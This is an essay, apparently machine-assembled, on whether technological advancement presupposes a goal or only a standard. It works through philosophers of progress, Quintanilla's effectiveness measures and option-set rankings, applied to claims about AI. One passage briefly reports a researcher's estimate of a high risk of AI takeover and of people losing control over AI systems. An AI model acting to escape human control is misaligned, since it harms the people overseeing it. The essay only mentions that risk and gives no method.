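# Does technological advancement presuppose a goal? Progress, direction and claims about where AI is heading

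## Change, direction and progress: the words and the question

Technological advancement, or technological progress, is change for the better in people's tools, methods and know-how. Most of the difficulty in that definition comes from the word "better", because calling one state of technology better than another ranks the two, and a ranking needs a rule. Philosophers and historians disagree about where the rule comes from. Biologists have met the same problem in evolution, where it is tempting to describe the way species change over millions of years as improvement. Whether the rule has to be somebody's goal matters for much of the current discussion of artificial intelligence (AI), because people often speak as if AI were heading in a direction that nobody had to choose.

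When a friend asked the economist Tyler Cowen what could stop or significantly slow "the advance of AI", he answered, "Not much." In *Nothing Can Stop the AI Revolution*, Cowen writes that he expects the exact speed to vary with economic and political circumstances, but he thinks "the logic of artificial intelligence" will matter most. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, said in a speech quoted in TechRadar's *Quote of the day by ex-OpenAI chief scientist* that "AI will keep getting better". People who find the prospect alarming describe it in much the same way. According to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026), the safety researcher Paul Christiano told an audience in Toronto that the current pace cannot last indefinitely, but that there is no evidence of a slowdown coming within four years.

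Taken at full strength, "AI advances" makes three claims. The first is that AI systems are changing. The second is that the changes run in one direction, so one system can be called further along than another. The third is that further along is better. Someone could accept the first claim and deny the second, or accept the first two and doubt the third. Asking only how fast AI is advancing skips these questions, which come first because speed can't be measured without a scale.

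### Direction without improvement

Technical change is any difference over time in people's tools, methods or know-how, whether or not it is an improvement. A workshop makes a technical change when it replaces its brass fittings with steel ones, and another if it returns to brass the next year. A direction is a sustained tendency of a process to move one way along a stated scale. The scale has to be stated because a process can rise on one scale and fall on another. The workshop's fittings, for example, may grow steadily lighter and steadily less durable. A standard is a rule for ranking states as better or worse, such as "the lighter the better", whereas weight in grams is only a scale. An advance is a change that is an improvement by some standard.

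In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Progress* (2002), the philosopher Ilkka Niiniluoto writes that "progress" is a normative concept, meaning that it carries a value judgement, while "change" and "development" are neutral and descriptive. A step from stage A to stage B is progress only if B is better than A in some respect, relative to some standard. Niiniluoto is writing about science, but the definition is not specific to it.

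Niiniluoto also considers an attempt to avoid the value judgement. The "naturalist" programme in science studies would replace questions about what good science is with questions about what scientists have in fact done, so that a historian could derive the standard from the historical record. Niiniluoto replies that scientists themselves disagree about what good science is, and that a definition of progress has to let us appraise the choices scientific communities made, could have made and will make. We could not use a standard copied from actual events to criticise those events. The reply applies at least as strongly to technology. If "advance" meant whatever engineers do next, the statement that technology advances would be true whatever they did and would tell us nothing. He makes a similar point, on a smaller scale, about citation counts: a paper that many others cite has certainly moved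 its field, but if science has a goal, a move in the wrong direction is not progress.

The evolutionary biologist Francisco Ayala treats direction as a separate component of progress. In *Human Evolution and Progress*, a short statement of his analysis on the website of CARTA, a research centre for human origins, he defines progress as directional change toward a better state. The definition has a descriptive element (directional change has taken place) and an evaluative one (the change is an improvement). Moya and Latorre (2024), in *Francisco J. Ayala*, explain how he reached it by comparing progress with related concepts. All progress involves change, but many changes are not progressive. Evolution, which is prolonged change, need not be progressive either. Even an evolutionary trend, which has a direction, counts as progress only if something improves.

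A process can have a clear direction without being an improvement. Caruana (2002), in *Science and Progress*, uses the example of the second law of thermodynamics, under which the entropy of a closed system (roughly, its disorder) always increases as the system moves from less probable states to more probable ones. Yet no one calls it an advance when a cup of coffee cools to room temperature, because coming later in a sequence does not make a state better. Caruana says that to call a sequence progress, one needs an objective feature by which to order the states and then a decision about which end of the order is better. Measurement can provide the order but can't settle which end is better.

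Biologists' proposed measures of progress show how either step can go wrong. One proposal ranked organisms by how much genetic information they carry. The ordering was a problem because nobody had defined the quantity precisely, and the amount of DNA in a species does not track the species' complexity. Another equated progress with the expansion of life, meaning more species and a greater mass of living matter. This ordering is clear, but Caruana objects that more is not always better, citing human overpopulation. Ayala considered an organism's ability to obtain and process information about its surroundings one of the most meaningful criteria, and this ability is most developed in humans. Critics answered that people had picked the criterion that puts people on top. Bacteria can synthesise all their own components, which humans cannot, so a standard of self-sufficiency would rank bacteria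 higher. Caruana concludes only that bacteria are better in some respects, and that anyone who wants to rank humans highest must first defend the standard. Biologists and philosophers are still looking for a standard they can defend. De Cesare (2026), in *Organic Progress and Evolutionary Theory*, defines progress as "change towards the better" and argues that living things have a specific kind of value of their own, which makes talk of improvement meaningful.

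"Better" here can mean better at something, without any moral judgement. Moya and Latorre report that Ayala insisted on this point. A sharper knife is a better knife, whatever its owner does with it. So the evaluative part of "advance" can be quite modest, and a person can call a new weapon an advance in weaponry without praising its use.

Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter, two professors at the University of Sydney, dispute the claim that AI is heading in a direction. In a passage in The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*, they write that there is "no single ladder that humans and machines are climbing", and that AI already far exceeds people at some tasks but is hopeless at others that any child can do. This is a good objection to the idea that every system can be ranked on one scale called intelligence. But AI systems could still be improving steadily on many separate scales, each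 of which somebody would have to name.

### A word that describes and evaluates

The descriptive and evaluative parts of progress are easy to separate on inspection, but people often confuse them because the word "progress" both describes and evaluates. Philosophers call such terms "thick". To call an act cruel, for example, is to say something about the suffering it causes and also to condemn it. "Good" is thin by comparison, since it evaluates but describes next to nothing. Dellsén (2021), in *Understanding scientific progress*, classes scientific progress, in contrast to scientific change, as a thick concept. To say that science made progress between two dates is to say that something in science improved in that time.

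Dellsén argues that the definition of progress affects what people ought to spend time and money on. If a research project's success would count as progress on one account but not on a rival account, then only the first account gives scientists a reason to pursue the project, other things being equal. Dellsén also notes that progress requires something to improve, but the world as a whole may be no better, because other things may have got worse in the meantime. The same seems right for technology. Calling a new engine an advance gives some reason for building it, but there may be stronger reasons against.

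"Progress" and "advance" also have an older use that implies no improvement, as when doctors speak of the progress of a disease or an advanced tumour. Jason Crawford, who writes on the history and philosophy of progress, begins The Roots of Progress' *What is progress?* with this use. In its most basic meaning, he says, progress is advancement along a path, or from one state to another "considered more advanced by some standard", and in that sense it can be good, neutral or bad. His "standard" is broader than the one defined above. The stages of a disease put patients in an order without ranking the later stages as better, so in the vocabulary of scale and standard the disease has a direction but makes no advance.

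People switch between the two uses when they talk about AI. In the lecture that BetaKit reports, Christiano thought it reasonably likely that there would be another ten years of "progress" before any deceleration, but he also saw a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. These views are consistent if "progress" has roughly the sense it has in a hospital, or if he means that the systems become better at tasks while the world becomes more dangerous. Cowen's "advance" could be read the same way. But a listener who takes the word in its thick sense will hear an endorsement, which evidence that the systems are moving along some scale does not by itself support.

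### The device, its users and their lives

Even when a speaker clearly means improvement, it may be unclear what has improved. Crawford distinguishes "progress in capabilities", our ability to do whatever we decide on, from "progress in outcomes", advancement toward what is ultimately good, which for a humanist means human well-being. He describes technological progress itself as more inventions that work better, whether more powerfully, reliably or efficiently, and that enable us to do more. Those last two criteria are distinct, because a device can work better without enabling anyone to do more. We can therefore judge a technical change at three levels: how the device performs, what people can do with it, and how their lives go.

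Suppose an engineer designs a pump that lifts twice as much water for each litre of fuel. A bench test can show that the pump performs better. It improves what farmers can do only if they can afford to buy it and can run and repair it, which would let them water their fields in the dry season. If every farmer in the valley installs one and the water table drops until the wells fail, their lives may get worse even though each of them gained an ability. Their lives can also improve without a better pump, as when they keep their old ones, agree on a fair rota and eat better as a result.

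Dellsén distinguishes between scientific changes that *constitute* progress and those that only *promote* it, which count as improvements only insofar as they bring about a later improvement or make one more likely. The distinction also fits here. To someone whose standard is human well-being, the better pump at most promotes progress, while to a pump engineer it may already constitute progress. The two can agree on every measurement and still describe the event differently.

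The figures that people most often cite for AI measure how systems perform on tests. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which researchers score AI systems. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate. The reading list for 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, a discussion of when AI might match human abilities across the board, includes time horizons published by the testing organisation METR and a capabilities index from the research institute Epoch AI. Whether such results change what a hospital or a household can do also depends on price, access, skill and permission, and their connection to how anybody's life goes is even less direct.

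The historian Leo Marx thought that people had stopped noticing these gaps. In his 1987 essay "Does Improved Technology Mean Progress?", he answered that it could, provided people were able to say what the progress was toward. On his account, improved technology in the early American republic was a means to a just, republican society, so people could ask whether a machine served that end. By the late nineteenth century, the advance of technology had become the meaning of progress. The Frailest Thing's *Leo Marx on the Sources of our Technological Pessimism* (2011) quotes his later wording, in which the older formula was "imperceptibly transformed into a quite different technocratic commitment to improving 'technology'" as both the basis and the measure of progress. By that measure, a better machine is progress by definition, so there is no separate question of whether it helped.

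Marx connected this with a change in the word "technology", which had come to suggest "a disembodied autonomous causal agent of social change". In *Technology*, Marx (2010) even called the concept hazardous. Cowen's remark that the logic of artificial intelligence will set the pace is the kind of sentence Marx had in mind, because it makes the technology the grammatical subject and mentions no engineers, investors or customers.

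Crawford offers the best case for treating the levels together. When people speak of "progress" without qualification, he says, they mean material, social and human progress as a unified whole, and they assume that progress in capabilities generally leads to progress in outcomes. He argues that the different kinds of progress support one another and, over the long term, depend on one another, without claiming that they move in lockstep. He also thinks earlier believers were wrong to see progress as inevitable and to expect moral progress always to keep pace with material progress, an idea he considers the world wars and totalitarianism to have refuted. In his view, progress depends on choice and effort, and people have to steer it. Whether progress in AI in particular is inevitable needs a separate argument.

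This position is more careful than the one Marx criticised. Marx's technocrats made the link between machines and welfare true by definition, whereas Crawford states it as a premise about history, which evidence could count against. He lists the main objections himself. The harms and risks of material progress may outweigh its benefits, or the benefits may do little for happiness because people get used to them. Some critics, such as the biologist David Graber, reject human well-being as the final standard. Graber valued wild nature for its own sake and called humans a "cancer" on the Earth. Crawford also concedes that if "progress" turned out to be destructive, it would hardly deserve the name. He contrasts it with "growth", which everyone agrees is happening and some people oppose.

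The weak point is "on the whole". A generalisation about a couple of centuries of inventions can be true and still have exceptions, so it doesn't establish whether a given technology is one of them. Crawford similarly says that the sceptic's question, "progress towards what?", is urgent if the different forms of progress are diverging, but no major dilemma if they form a unified whole. Christiano worries that they may diverge with AI, as systems do more and more while people lose control over what happens to them. The historical record that supports Crawford's premise is some reason to expect that they won't, but it doesn't settle whether AI will be an exception.

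All of these writers use a standard, but they differ over which one. A goal is more specific than a standard, because it is an outcome that some person or group wants and acts to bring about. The farmers' harvest is a goal, and so was the just republic. Ayala's standards for organisms do not look like goals, and Moya and Latorre stress that the improvement he had in mind is an improvement *of* something and not *toward* something. Unlike the bacteria, however, technology is made by people on purpose, and philosophers dispute whether an advance in technology requires a goal or only a standard.

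## Does an advance need a goal, or only a standard?

The case for saying that every advance needs a goal has four premises:

1. An advance is an improvement.
2. An improvement needs a standard.
3. A standard comes from a goal.
4. A goal is an outcome that somebody desires.

If all four are true, every advance presupposes an outcome that somebody desires. Philosophy Now's *Evolution or Progress* reaches much the same conclusion by defining progress as an ideal such as literacy or justice, a gap between the ideal and the real state of affairs, and movement towards the ideal, which makes progress "goal-directed by definition". But an ideal need not be a goal, because there may be nobody acting to bring it about. If the children of a fishing village teach themselves to read because they like comics, the village improves when judged by the ideal of literacy, even though nobody set out to raise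 literacy there.

An advance is, by definition, an improvement. An improvement needs a standard, though this is a little less obvious because people often recognise an improvement before they can state the rule they are applying. Philosophers of science rely on this ability. According to Rowbottom (2023), in *Scientific Progress*, they usually start with episodes that seem to be steps forward, such as the detection of gravitational waves, and episodes that seem to be steps back, such as the hundreds of papers from the 1970s on "polywater", a supposed polymer of water that turned out to be something else. They rank the episodes and then ask what the better ones have in common. Anyone who ranks them consistently is already following a rule, even if they can't yet state it. Rowbottom adds that a complete rule has two parts, the kind of thing being compared (theories, say, or instruments) and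 the property that makes one of them better (truth, simplicity, scope). For kitchen knives, the things are blades and the property might be sharpness. Neither part refers to anyone's wishes, so the argument that an advance needs a goal depends on the claim that standards come from goals.

### The case for aims

Most of the debate about that claim concerns science. Hong Hui Choi's *Progress in Science* (2026) quotes Larry Laudan, who wrote in the 1980s that we can speak of progress only where there is movement "toward the satisfaction of a goal or aim". Alexander Bird applies the same idea to knowledge, arguing that if science aims at knowledge, then scientific progress is the accumulation of knowledge. In Rowbottom's reconstruction, a view like Bird's must assume that an activity progresses only by achieving its aim or coming closer to achieving it. Bird called it "almost tautologous" to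 measure the success of a knowledge-seeking activity by standards of knowledge. That is plausible, but it tells us which standard suits an activity only once we know what the activity is for. Other standards might not come from an activity's purpose.

Choi argues that progress requires an aim. When someone baking a chocolate cake melts the chocolate, sifts the flour and whips the egg whites, each change is progress towards the cake. If the cook instead scrambled the egg whites, froze the chocolate and whipped the flour, the ingredients would change just as much, but the changes would be regress. Since progress has an opposite, it has a direction, and Choi holds that the aim provides it, because a change counts as progress or regress depending on whether it brings the cook closer to the cake or further from it. In Choi's view, this also explains why progress carries a value judgement when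 mere change does not.

The example works because nothing about chocolate makes it better melted than frozen. If the cook had wanted ice cream, freezing the chocolate might have been the right step. When steps matter only as means, we need some way to tell which direction is forward, and an aim can provide one. But a standard can too, since any rule for ranking states can rank a later state below an earlier one. A doctor who compares a patient's blood pressure with a healthy range can tell recovery from relapse without asking what anyone is trying to achieve.

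Choi's full definition creates a further difficulty for the claim that all standards come from goals. Choi says that achieving an aim is not enough for progress, because the aim may be trivial or bad. From 1975 to 1988 the US senator William Proxmire gave Golden Fleece Awards to what he considered the most outrageous examples of federal waste, often publicly funded research. Choi agrees with Proxmire that some aims in science are not valuable, but does not endorse his choices. Choi therefore defines progress as achieving good aims or moving towards them, and regress as achieving bad ones.

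Something must then distinguish good aims from bad ones. If it is a further aim, we can ask whether that aim is good, and so on without end. If it is something else, at least one standard does not come from an aim. Choi leaves the choice of value theory open. One option is Rowbottom's, on which an aim is good for an agent insofar as it promotes or constitutes the agent's values. That would end the regress at what the agent values, which need not be anything the agent is trying to bring about.

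### Improvement against one's own aim

Dellsén endorsed the link between progress and aims in print in 2016, but now rejects it. In *Scientific Progress: Normative, but Aimless* (2025), he distinguishes two versions. On the weaker version, if science aims at something, then it makes progress insofar as it achieves that thing or gets closer to it. The stronger version adds that this counts as progress *because* science aims at it. Dellsén thinks both are false. He doubts that science has an aim at all. Individual scientists have aims, but these include publishing in *Nature*, winning a Nobel Prize and negotiating a higher salary, and science does not progress whenever a scientist achieves one of them. His main argument, though, grants for the sake of discussion that science does have an aim.

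His first example is that sharpening a knife improves it, at least in its ability to cut, although a knife has no aims. He then imagines a friend who smokes, eats badly and avoids exercise because he wants to ruin his health. You hide his cigarettes, bring him good food and take him for walks. If his health improves, you can properly say he has made progress with it, even though he was aiming at the opposite. It would be absurd to call a decline in his health progress without qualification, even though that is what he wanted.

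Dellsén concedes that people also use "progress" in another sense. In an example he credits to the philosopher Daniel Stoljar, an opponent of Russia's invasion of Ukraine says that the Russian army has made progress in its advance. The speaker is judging the advance by the army's own aim, whether or not that aim is legitimate. Dellsén calls this *internal-aim progress*, which is progress relative to the aim of whatever makes or undergoes it. The friend makes progress in this sense even as his health collapses.

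In both examples, somebody still has a goal. The person sharpening the knife wants it sharp, and you want your friend to be healthy even though he does not. A defender of the four-premise argument could therefore drop the claim that the improving thing must have the goal and say only that somebody must. But suppose you never intervene, and the friend smokes less because the only tobacconist within walking distance retires. Nobody aimed at his recovery, yet his doctor can still see that he has recovered. The defender might answer that people have a concept of health because they generally care about being healthy. That is probably true, and it explains why they keep the standard, but someone's health can still improve without anyone achieving a goal.

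Insa Lawler comes to the same conclusion in *Does Scientific Progress Need Aims?* (2025). In a passage that Choi quotes, she says that the concept of scientific progress requires no aims or goals: "We only need standards/criteria to measure the improvements." According to Choi, defenders of aims complain that the aimless approach has so far produced suggestive metaphors but no precise definition of scientific progress. This is a reasonable complaint about a research programme, since anyone who says that criteria are enough ought to supply some. But it doesn't show that the concept of progress requires aims, and for many artefacts the criteria are easy to supply, such as sharpness for a blade.

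Which kind of progress we should care about depends on why we are asking. Dellsén thinks that philosophers of science should set internal-aim progress aside, because their debate is meant to help us judge which research is worth doing and publicly funding. He imagines a science whose only aim is to make most of humanity subordinate to a select few, and whose members publish fraudulent articles claiming that everyone else is biologically inferior. If they succeed, they make internal-aim progress, but nobody should fund their work. Dellsén argues that objecting that this enterprise would no longer be a science concedes his main point, because we would then have to judge an enterprise's aims before we could count its successes as scientific progress.

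In technology, people have good reasons to ask about both kinds of progress. A ministry choosing which energy research to fund needs to know what is worth having. An intelligence analyst following a hostile country's missile programme needs to know how close the engineers are to achieving their own aims, so internal-aim progress is the right notion there.

### Two senses of "goal"

The word "goal" can mean either something a person is trying to do or an end towards which a process tends by itself. Choi calls the first an aim and the second a telos, a Greek word usually translated as "end" or "purpose". An aim is a psychological state, an intention. A telos in Aristotle's sense is more like an inherent force, such as the one that supposedly makes a carnivore's front teeth grow sharp without anybody desiring it. The premise that a goal must be an outcome somebody desires is therefore false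 if "goal" means telos. It is close to true by definition if "goal" means aim, but then the claim that every standard comes from a goal is much harder to defend. The argument looks stronger than it is when "goal" changes meaning between the two claims.

The same ambiguity makes it hard to say what Philip Kitcher believes about progress. As Choi recounts, Kitcher held in 1993 that scientific progress consists in achieving goals that all people share or ought to share. By 2015 he thought this was a mistake that came from conceiving of progress as teleological. He also saw a practical difficulty with any fixed list of goals, because a single episode may bring science closer to some of them and further from others. "How do you do the accounting?" he asked. In his later work, people make progress by solving the problems in front of them. An aspiring pianist, for example, evens out her trills and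 comes to understand the structure of the pieces she plays, without needing a final goal to guide the whole sequence. Kabir Bakshi describes a similar change of outlook as a move from "progress toward" to "progress from".

Choi argues that Kitcher has not given up aims. The pianist wants smoother trills, so each step has an aim, and Kitcher rejects only a single aim for the entire series. In *Against Global Aims for Science* (2024), Lusk and Elliott defend the related position that local aims are enough to support the norms of science and that the burden of proof lies with anyone who claims science has global ones.

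Quintanilla (1998), in *Technical Systems and Technical Progress*, distinguishes mathematically between a series with an end point and one without. He calls a process progressive if the value of some variable in it keeps increasing over time, which by itself is only a direction. The progress is teleological if the function describing the process has a limit, and purely cumulative if it has no definite limit. Scientists who accept a better theory know more than before, and they usually discover new problems as well. Quintanilla points out that we can say this without assuming that they are closer to a final and complete truth, or even that such a truth exists.

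Technology can therefore also advance without anyone having the end result in mind, so we can drop the version of the goal thesis that requires this. Generations of shipwrights could each have fixed the faults in the ships they knew and together produced a vessel that none of them had imagined. Kitcher's account still ties progress to people's interests, because a problem has to be a problem *for* somebody. That is a weaker requirement than having a goal, since people can have a problem, such as lead in their drinking water, without knowing about it or trying to solve it.

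### Are the standards only preferences?

Rowbottom also denies that science has overarching aims, but he draws a more sceptical conclusion than Dellsén, proposing that the standards for judging progress are ultimately subjective. As Dellsén explains the view, the statement that scientific progress consists in growing knowledge is false if the speaker assumes that an objective standard makes it true, but it can be true if the speaker has in mind only a standard that individuals or groups impose. Rowbottom thinks we would typically do better to stop using the word "progress" and talk about imposed standards or values instead.

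Part of his case comes from the philosopher J. L. Mackie, who argued that objective values would be very strange, since it is hard to say how they came to exist or how anyone could find out about them. Rowbottom thinks that objective standards of progress are even less plausible than objective moral standards. Objective moral standards would at least explain why we feel so strongly that torturing kittens for fun is wrong, whereas nobody has a comparable feeling about scientists who accept a flawed theory uncritically and spend their careers refining its details.

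Dellsén replies that Mackie's puzzle affects every normative claim, so it gives us no special reason to be suspicious of progress. He also thinks standards of progress can explain things other than strong feelings. For example, journals normally retract articles found to contain fabricated data, and one natural explanation is that it is better for other scientists not to be misled. Dellsén argues that if we replaced "better" with "better by the standards that I and like-minded people accept", we would no longer have explained why it is better without qualification.

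Neither reply shows that there are objective standards. The comparison with other normative claims shows at most that claims about progress are at least as defensible as those claims, which may themselves be hard to defend. Dellsén also acknowledges that a thorough sceptic will deny that anything is better full stop, and so will see nothing to explain.

Even if Rowbottom is right, that does little to support the four-premise argument. Standards would then depend on what somebody values, which is close to saying that they come from goals, but people can value something without pursuing it. The values would also be those of whoever judges the change, who may have had no part in making it. A historian who values accuracy can rank two old clocks by how well they keep time, even if the clockmakers cared more about the moving figures.

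### Things made for a use

A knife is for cutting, but it is debatable whether a scientific theory is *for* anything, so philosophers of technology have more reason than philosophers of science to tie advance to purpose. Henryk Skolimowski argued in "The Structure of Thinking in Technology" (1966) that scientific progress is the growth of knowledge, whereas technological progress is making objects of a given kind more effective. He thought that effectiveness means chiefly accuracy for surveyors, durability for civil engineers and efficiency for mechanical engineers. Niiniluoto took up the idea in a 1984 book, in a passage that Quintanilla quotes, and defined technological progress by the ability of new tools "to perform effectively their intended function or use".

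Lenk (1997), in *Progress, Values, and Responsibility*, similarly says that judging technical progress involves a comparison with a state that people ought to aim at. Yet his criteria for such judgements include longer life, safety, greater precision, higher speed and lower cost. An engineer can apply any of these to a machine without finding out what its maker intended.

Quintanilla makes the dependence on purpose explicit. The thing he evaluates is a *technical system*, which is an artefact together with its user and the materials it works on. For a washing machine, the system includes the clothes, water, soap and electricity, as well as the person who loads the drum and selects the programme. Let O be the set of results that the user intends and R the set of results that the system actually produces. Effectiveness, F, is the share of the intended results that the system achieves:

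F = |O ∩ R| / |O|

The numerator is the number of results that are both intended and achieved. Efficiency, E, has the same numerator but divides by the number of results that are intended, achieved or both, so that unwanted results lower the score:

E = |O ∩ R| / |O ∪ R|

Suppose the user wants four results, and an old machine delivers three of them plus one unwanted result. Its effectiveness is 3/4 and its efficiency is 3/5. A new machine delivers all four but also produces six unwanted results, so its effectiveness is 1 and its efficiency is 4/10. The new machine is an advance in effectiveness but a step back in efficiency. Quintanilla's examples of effective but inefficient techniques include killing flies with sledgehammers and fighting plagues with DDT.

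Both formulas need a set of intended results. If there were none, F would be zero divided by zero, and E would be zero for any system that did anything. So in this theory the standard comes from a goal, but the goal does not have to be worthy. Quintanilla considers it an advantage of his definition that the score does not depend on the objectives' economic, social or moral value. One user may care most about saving water and electricity and another about getting the clothes thoroughly white, but they can still agree on what each intended and what the machine did.

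But the count is less neutral than he suggests, because somebody has to decide whether "clean clothes" is one objective or three (no stains, no smell and no greyness), and that decision can change the score.

Peter Geach's paper "Good and Evil" (1956) helps explain why the goal can belong to someone other than the speaker. A red car is red and is a car, but a big flea is only big for a flea. Geach argued that "good" always works like "big" in this respect, so we need to know what kind of thing something is before we can tell what would make it a good one. The noun "knife" implies a standard, so a person can call one knife better than another without wanting to cut anything. Other nouns imply no standard, or not enough of one. "A better alloy" is incomplete until somebody adds "for turbine blades" or "for coins".

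The same is true of instruments of torture. Suppose a government's interrogators obtain a new one that causes more pain and leaves fewer marks than the old one. It is a better instrument of torture, and a campaigner who wants every such device destroyed can say so without contradicting herself. She may even find it more alarming because it is better. The comparison also doesn't require anyone alive to want what the instrument does. After the regime has fallen and its interrogators have died, a museum curator can still work out which of two instruments would have served its purpose better. The standard came from somebody's goal, but it can be applied when nobody has that goal any more.

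Dellsén could describe the new instrument as internal-aim progress for the torturers. Under Choi's definition, extended from science to technology, it would be regress, because the aim it achieves is bad. Choi's usage is useful when people are deciding what to build, since it avoids recommending something terrible by calling it "progress". But it leaves no simple way to state the fact that worries the campaigner. It is clearer to say that the instrument is an advance in instruments of torture, and that the world is worse for having it.

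Some historians are wary of talk of technological progress. Basalla, in *The Evolution of Technology* (1988), sets out to explain why societies adopt some artefacts over others without appealing to biological necessity or technological progress. He accepts claims of progress only in a particular technology, over a limited period, within one culture and relative to a narrowly specified goal. On these terms, a historian could say that locomotives improved at hauling coal over a given thirty years, but not that technology as a whole advanced. The restriction is sensible, but "goal" may be too strong a word. The historian needs a criterion, such as tonnes hauled per tonne of fuel, and can apply it whether or not the railway companies were trying to save fuel.

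### Whose goal counts?

Even when a standard does come from a goal, the people affected by a technology may have different goals. In 1412 Walter Kesenger proposed to build a wheel for spinning silk thread in Cologne. The city council found that many people who spun silk for a living would be ruined, and ruled that nobody was to build such a wheel "now or at any time hereafter". Gorokhov (1998), in *A New Interpretation of Technological Progress*, quotes the declaration as an example of medieval resistance to invention. Kesenger presumably saw the wheel as an advance, and a merchant hoping for cheaper thread might have agreed, but the spinners stood to lose their living. They could all have agreed on how much thread the wheel could spin in a day and still disagreed about whether it was an advance.

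A maker's goals are relevant to a product's quality only if they concern what the product is supposed to do for somebody. The maker decides what the product is for, but also has other goals, and some are as irrelevant to its quality as a scientist's salary is to the progress of science. For example, a manufacturer may want customers to replace their phones every two years. A battery that wears out on schedule serves that goal very well, but it doesn't make the phone better.

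The standard might be the buyer's, and the buyer is not always the user. A hospital manager may buy a records system to reduce billing errors, while the nurses who use it want to spend less time typing. If a new version catches more errors but takes longer to fill in, it is an advance by the manager's standard but not by the nurses'. Quintanilla's formulas favour the user or operator, because in his definition these are the people who conceive of the system's objectives.

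Bystanders fare worst in this kind of calculation, because harm to them enters Quintanilla's efficiency score only as an unwanted result, and a simple count gives the same weight to an annoying hum as to a poisoned river. Niiniluoto noticed that such harms often cause disagreement. He wrote that people can speak unambiguously of progress in tractors, locomotives or computers once they have settled on a set of technological values and their weights. But if two groups weight harmful side effects on nature and society differently, their evaluations become "incommensurable", meaning they have no common measure.

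Engineers have tried to deal with this by writing down the competing values. The German engineers' association, the VDI, adopted a guideline on technology assessment in 1991 after twelve years of work. Lenk, a member of the drafting group, reproduces its list of values: technical function, the profitability of the firm, public wealth, safety, health, the quality of the environment, and personal and social development. The drafters wanted to make engineers and managers more aware of these values, and said that they could not relieve anyone of the responsibility for deciding.

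In *Scientific Progress: By-Whom or For-Whom?*, Dellsén raises a similar question about science. He observes that most accounts of scientific progress say what kind of cognitive change it is, such as an accumulation of knowledge, and he asks whose cognitive states matter. A discovery that only three specialists understand might be progress if their knowledge is what counts, but much less so if the public's is.

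Whose goal counts depends on the purpose of the judgment. A designer comparing two prototypes may need only the user's standard, but a city council deciding whether to allow a machine has to consider the people it would put out of work. What the council owes them is a moral and political question that can't be settled by defining "advance". Speakers can avoid much confusion by saying in what respect something is an advance, and for whom.

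The claim that advancement presupposes a desired outcome is therefore false on several readings. Someone can call something an advance without desiring the outcome, as a campaigner against torture might when describing a more effective method of torture. The outcome need not be anyone's current goal, and technology as a whole need not be moving towards an end. The claim is mostly true if it is about what causes advances, because people rarely improve a machine without trying to. But a potter whose kiln overheats may discover a harder glaze by accident, and that is still an advance in glazing.

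A weaker claim still holds. Every advance presupposes a standard, and for things made for a use, that standard usually comes from what somebody wanted them to do. The makers or users may no longer want that, and the person who calls the change an advance may never have wanted it.

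## Can advance be defined without anyone's goals?

If criteria are enough without aims, as Lawler argues, the question remains where the criteria come from. The rule "the sharper the better" mentions no goal, but people adopted it because they want to cut things. Historians have a particular reason to look for a standard independent of anyone's goals, since they compare societies that wanted very different things. In *No True Scotland*, the blogger criticalmaas asks which past societies should count as technological and considers admitting only those that served their people's welfare. He rejects the idea for historical work because it would exclude the techniques of oppressive societies, and because analytical categories should not carry so much moral weight.

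### The growing option set

One promising approach is to compare what people are able to do at two dates. Their option set is everything that they can do with the techniques and resources they have. Technology advances if people can still do everything they could do before, and can do something more. If A is the earlier option set and B the later one, the condition is

A ⊂ B

which means that every member of A is also a member of B, and that B has at least one member that A lacks. Cooks who can boil and roast, and who then learn to bake without forgetting anything, have a larger option set than before, even if none of them likes bread.

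In *Knowledge, Technology, and Economic Growth During the Industrial Revolution* (1999), the economic historian Joel Mokyr describes something close to an option set. Each society has a "metaset" of all the techniques feasible to it, and people use only a small part of it at any time. He defines a technique as a set of instructions for adapting means to "a well defined end", so every technique in the metaset has a purpose. But the purposes can be anyone's, and we don't have to rank them to see whether one metaset contains another.

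The definition is attractive because it seems to hold whatever one wants. If B contains all of A, a person who can choose freely from B can still have whatever they would have chosen from A, and perhaps something they like more. But if A contains something B lacks, such as the sound of a kind of flute that nobody can make any more, someone who cared only about hearing that flute would do worse with B. So B contains all of A exactly when there is no conceivable set of preferences under which A is better. The definition avoids relying on any one goal by requiring B to serve every goal, however odd, at least as well as A does.

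Few changes pass such a test. If the cooks learn to bake but forget how to roast, they go from {boil, roast} to {boil, bake}. Neither set contains the other, so inclusion gives only a partial order, which leaves some pairs unranked. Someone who thinks baking is worth more than roasting can rank these two sets, but only by adding the kind of standard we were trying to avoid.

Counting options looks like a neutral way to fill the gaps. Economists have studied it as a measure of freedom of choice, and Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, showed that only ranking sets by their number of options satisfies three plausible rules. The philosopher Martin van Hees (2004) explains the rules in *Freedom of choice and diversity of options*. Any two sets with one option each offer equal freedom, since neither offers a choice. Two options offer more freedom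 than either of them alone. Adding the same new option to two sets does not change which of them offers more freedom.

Pattanaik and Xu themselves considered this naive. Under their rules, a train alone offers as much freedom as a blue car alone, and adding a red car to both keeps them equal. A train and a red car therefore offer exactly as much freedom as a blue car and a red car, although a train is a much more substantial alternative to a red car than a blue car is.

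The obvious repair is to let a new option add more freedom the less it resembles the options already in the set. Van Hees shows that this can lead to a contradiction. Suppose someone may go to Greece for one, two, three or four weeks, and we measure how far each new option is from the nearest one in the set. The sets {1} and {4} offer equal freedom. If we add the three-week option to both sets, {1, 3} offers more freedom than {3, 4}, because three is further from one than from four. If we then add the two-week option, which is one week from the nearest option in either set, {1, 2, 3} offers more than {2, 3, 4}. But if we add the two-week option first and the three-week option second, the same reasoning shows that {2, 3, 4} offers more than {1, 2, 3}. Measuring from the furthest option instead leads to a similar contradiction.

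Van Hees mentions other approaches to diversity that do give consistent results. But using them would still require judging how different two options are, and that judgment tends to depend on what people want from the options. A red car and a blue one may be the same to a commuter, but not to a film director halfway through shooting a chase.

Amartya Sen objected that measures of this kind ignore preferences. Van Hees thinks that preferences affect how valuable freedom is, but that we can say what freedom is without referring to them. A defender of the option-set definition can similarly reply that whether an advance occurred depends on what people can do, even though its value depends on what they want. Inclusion fits this reply better than counting does, because it doesn't measure how large an advance is.

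### Lost techniques

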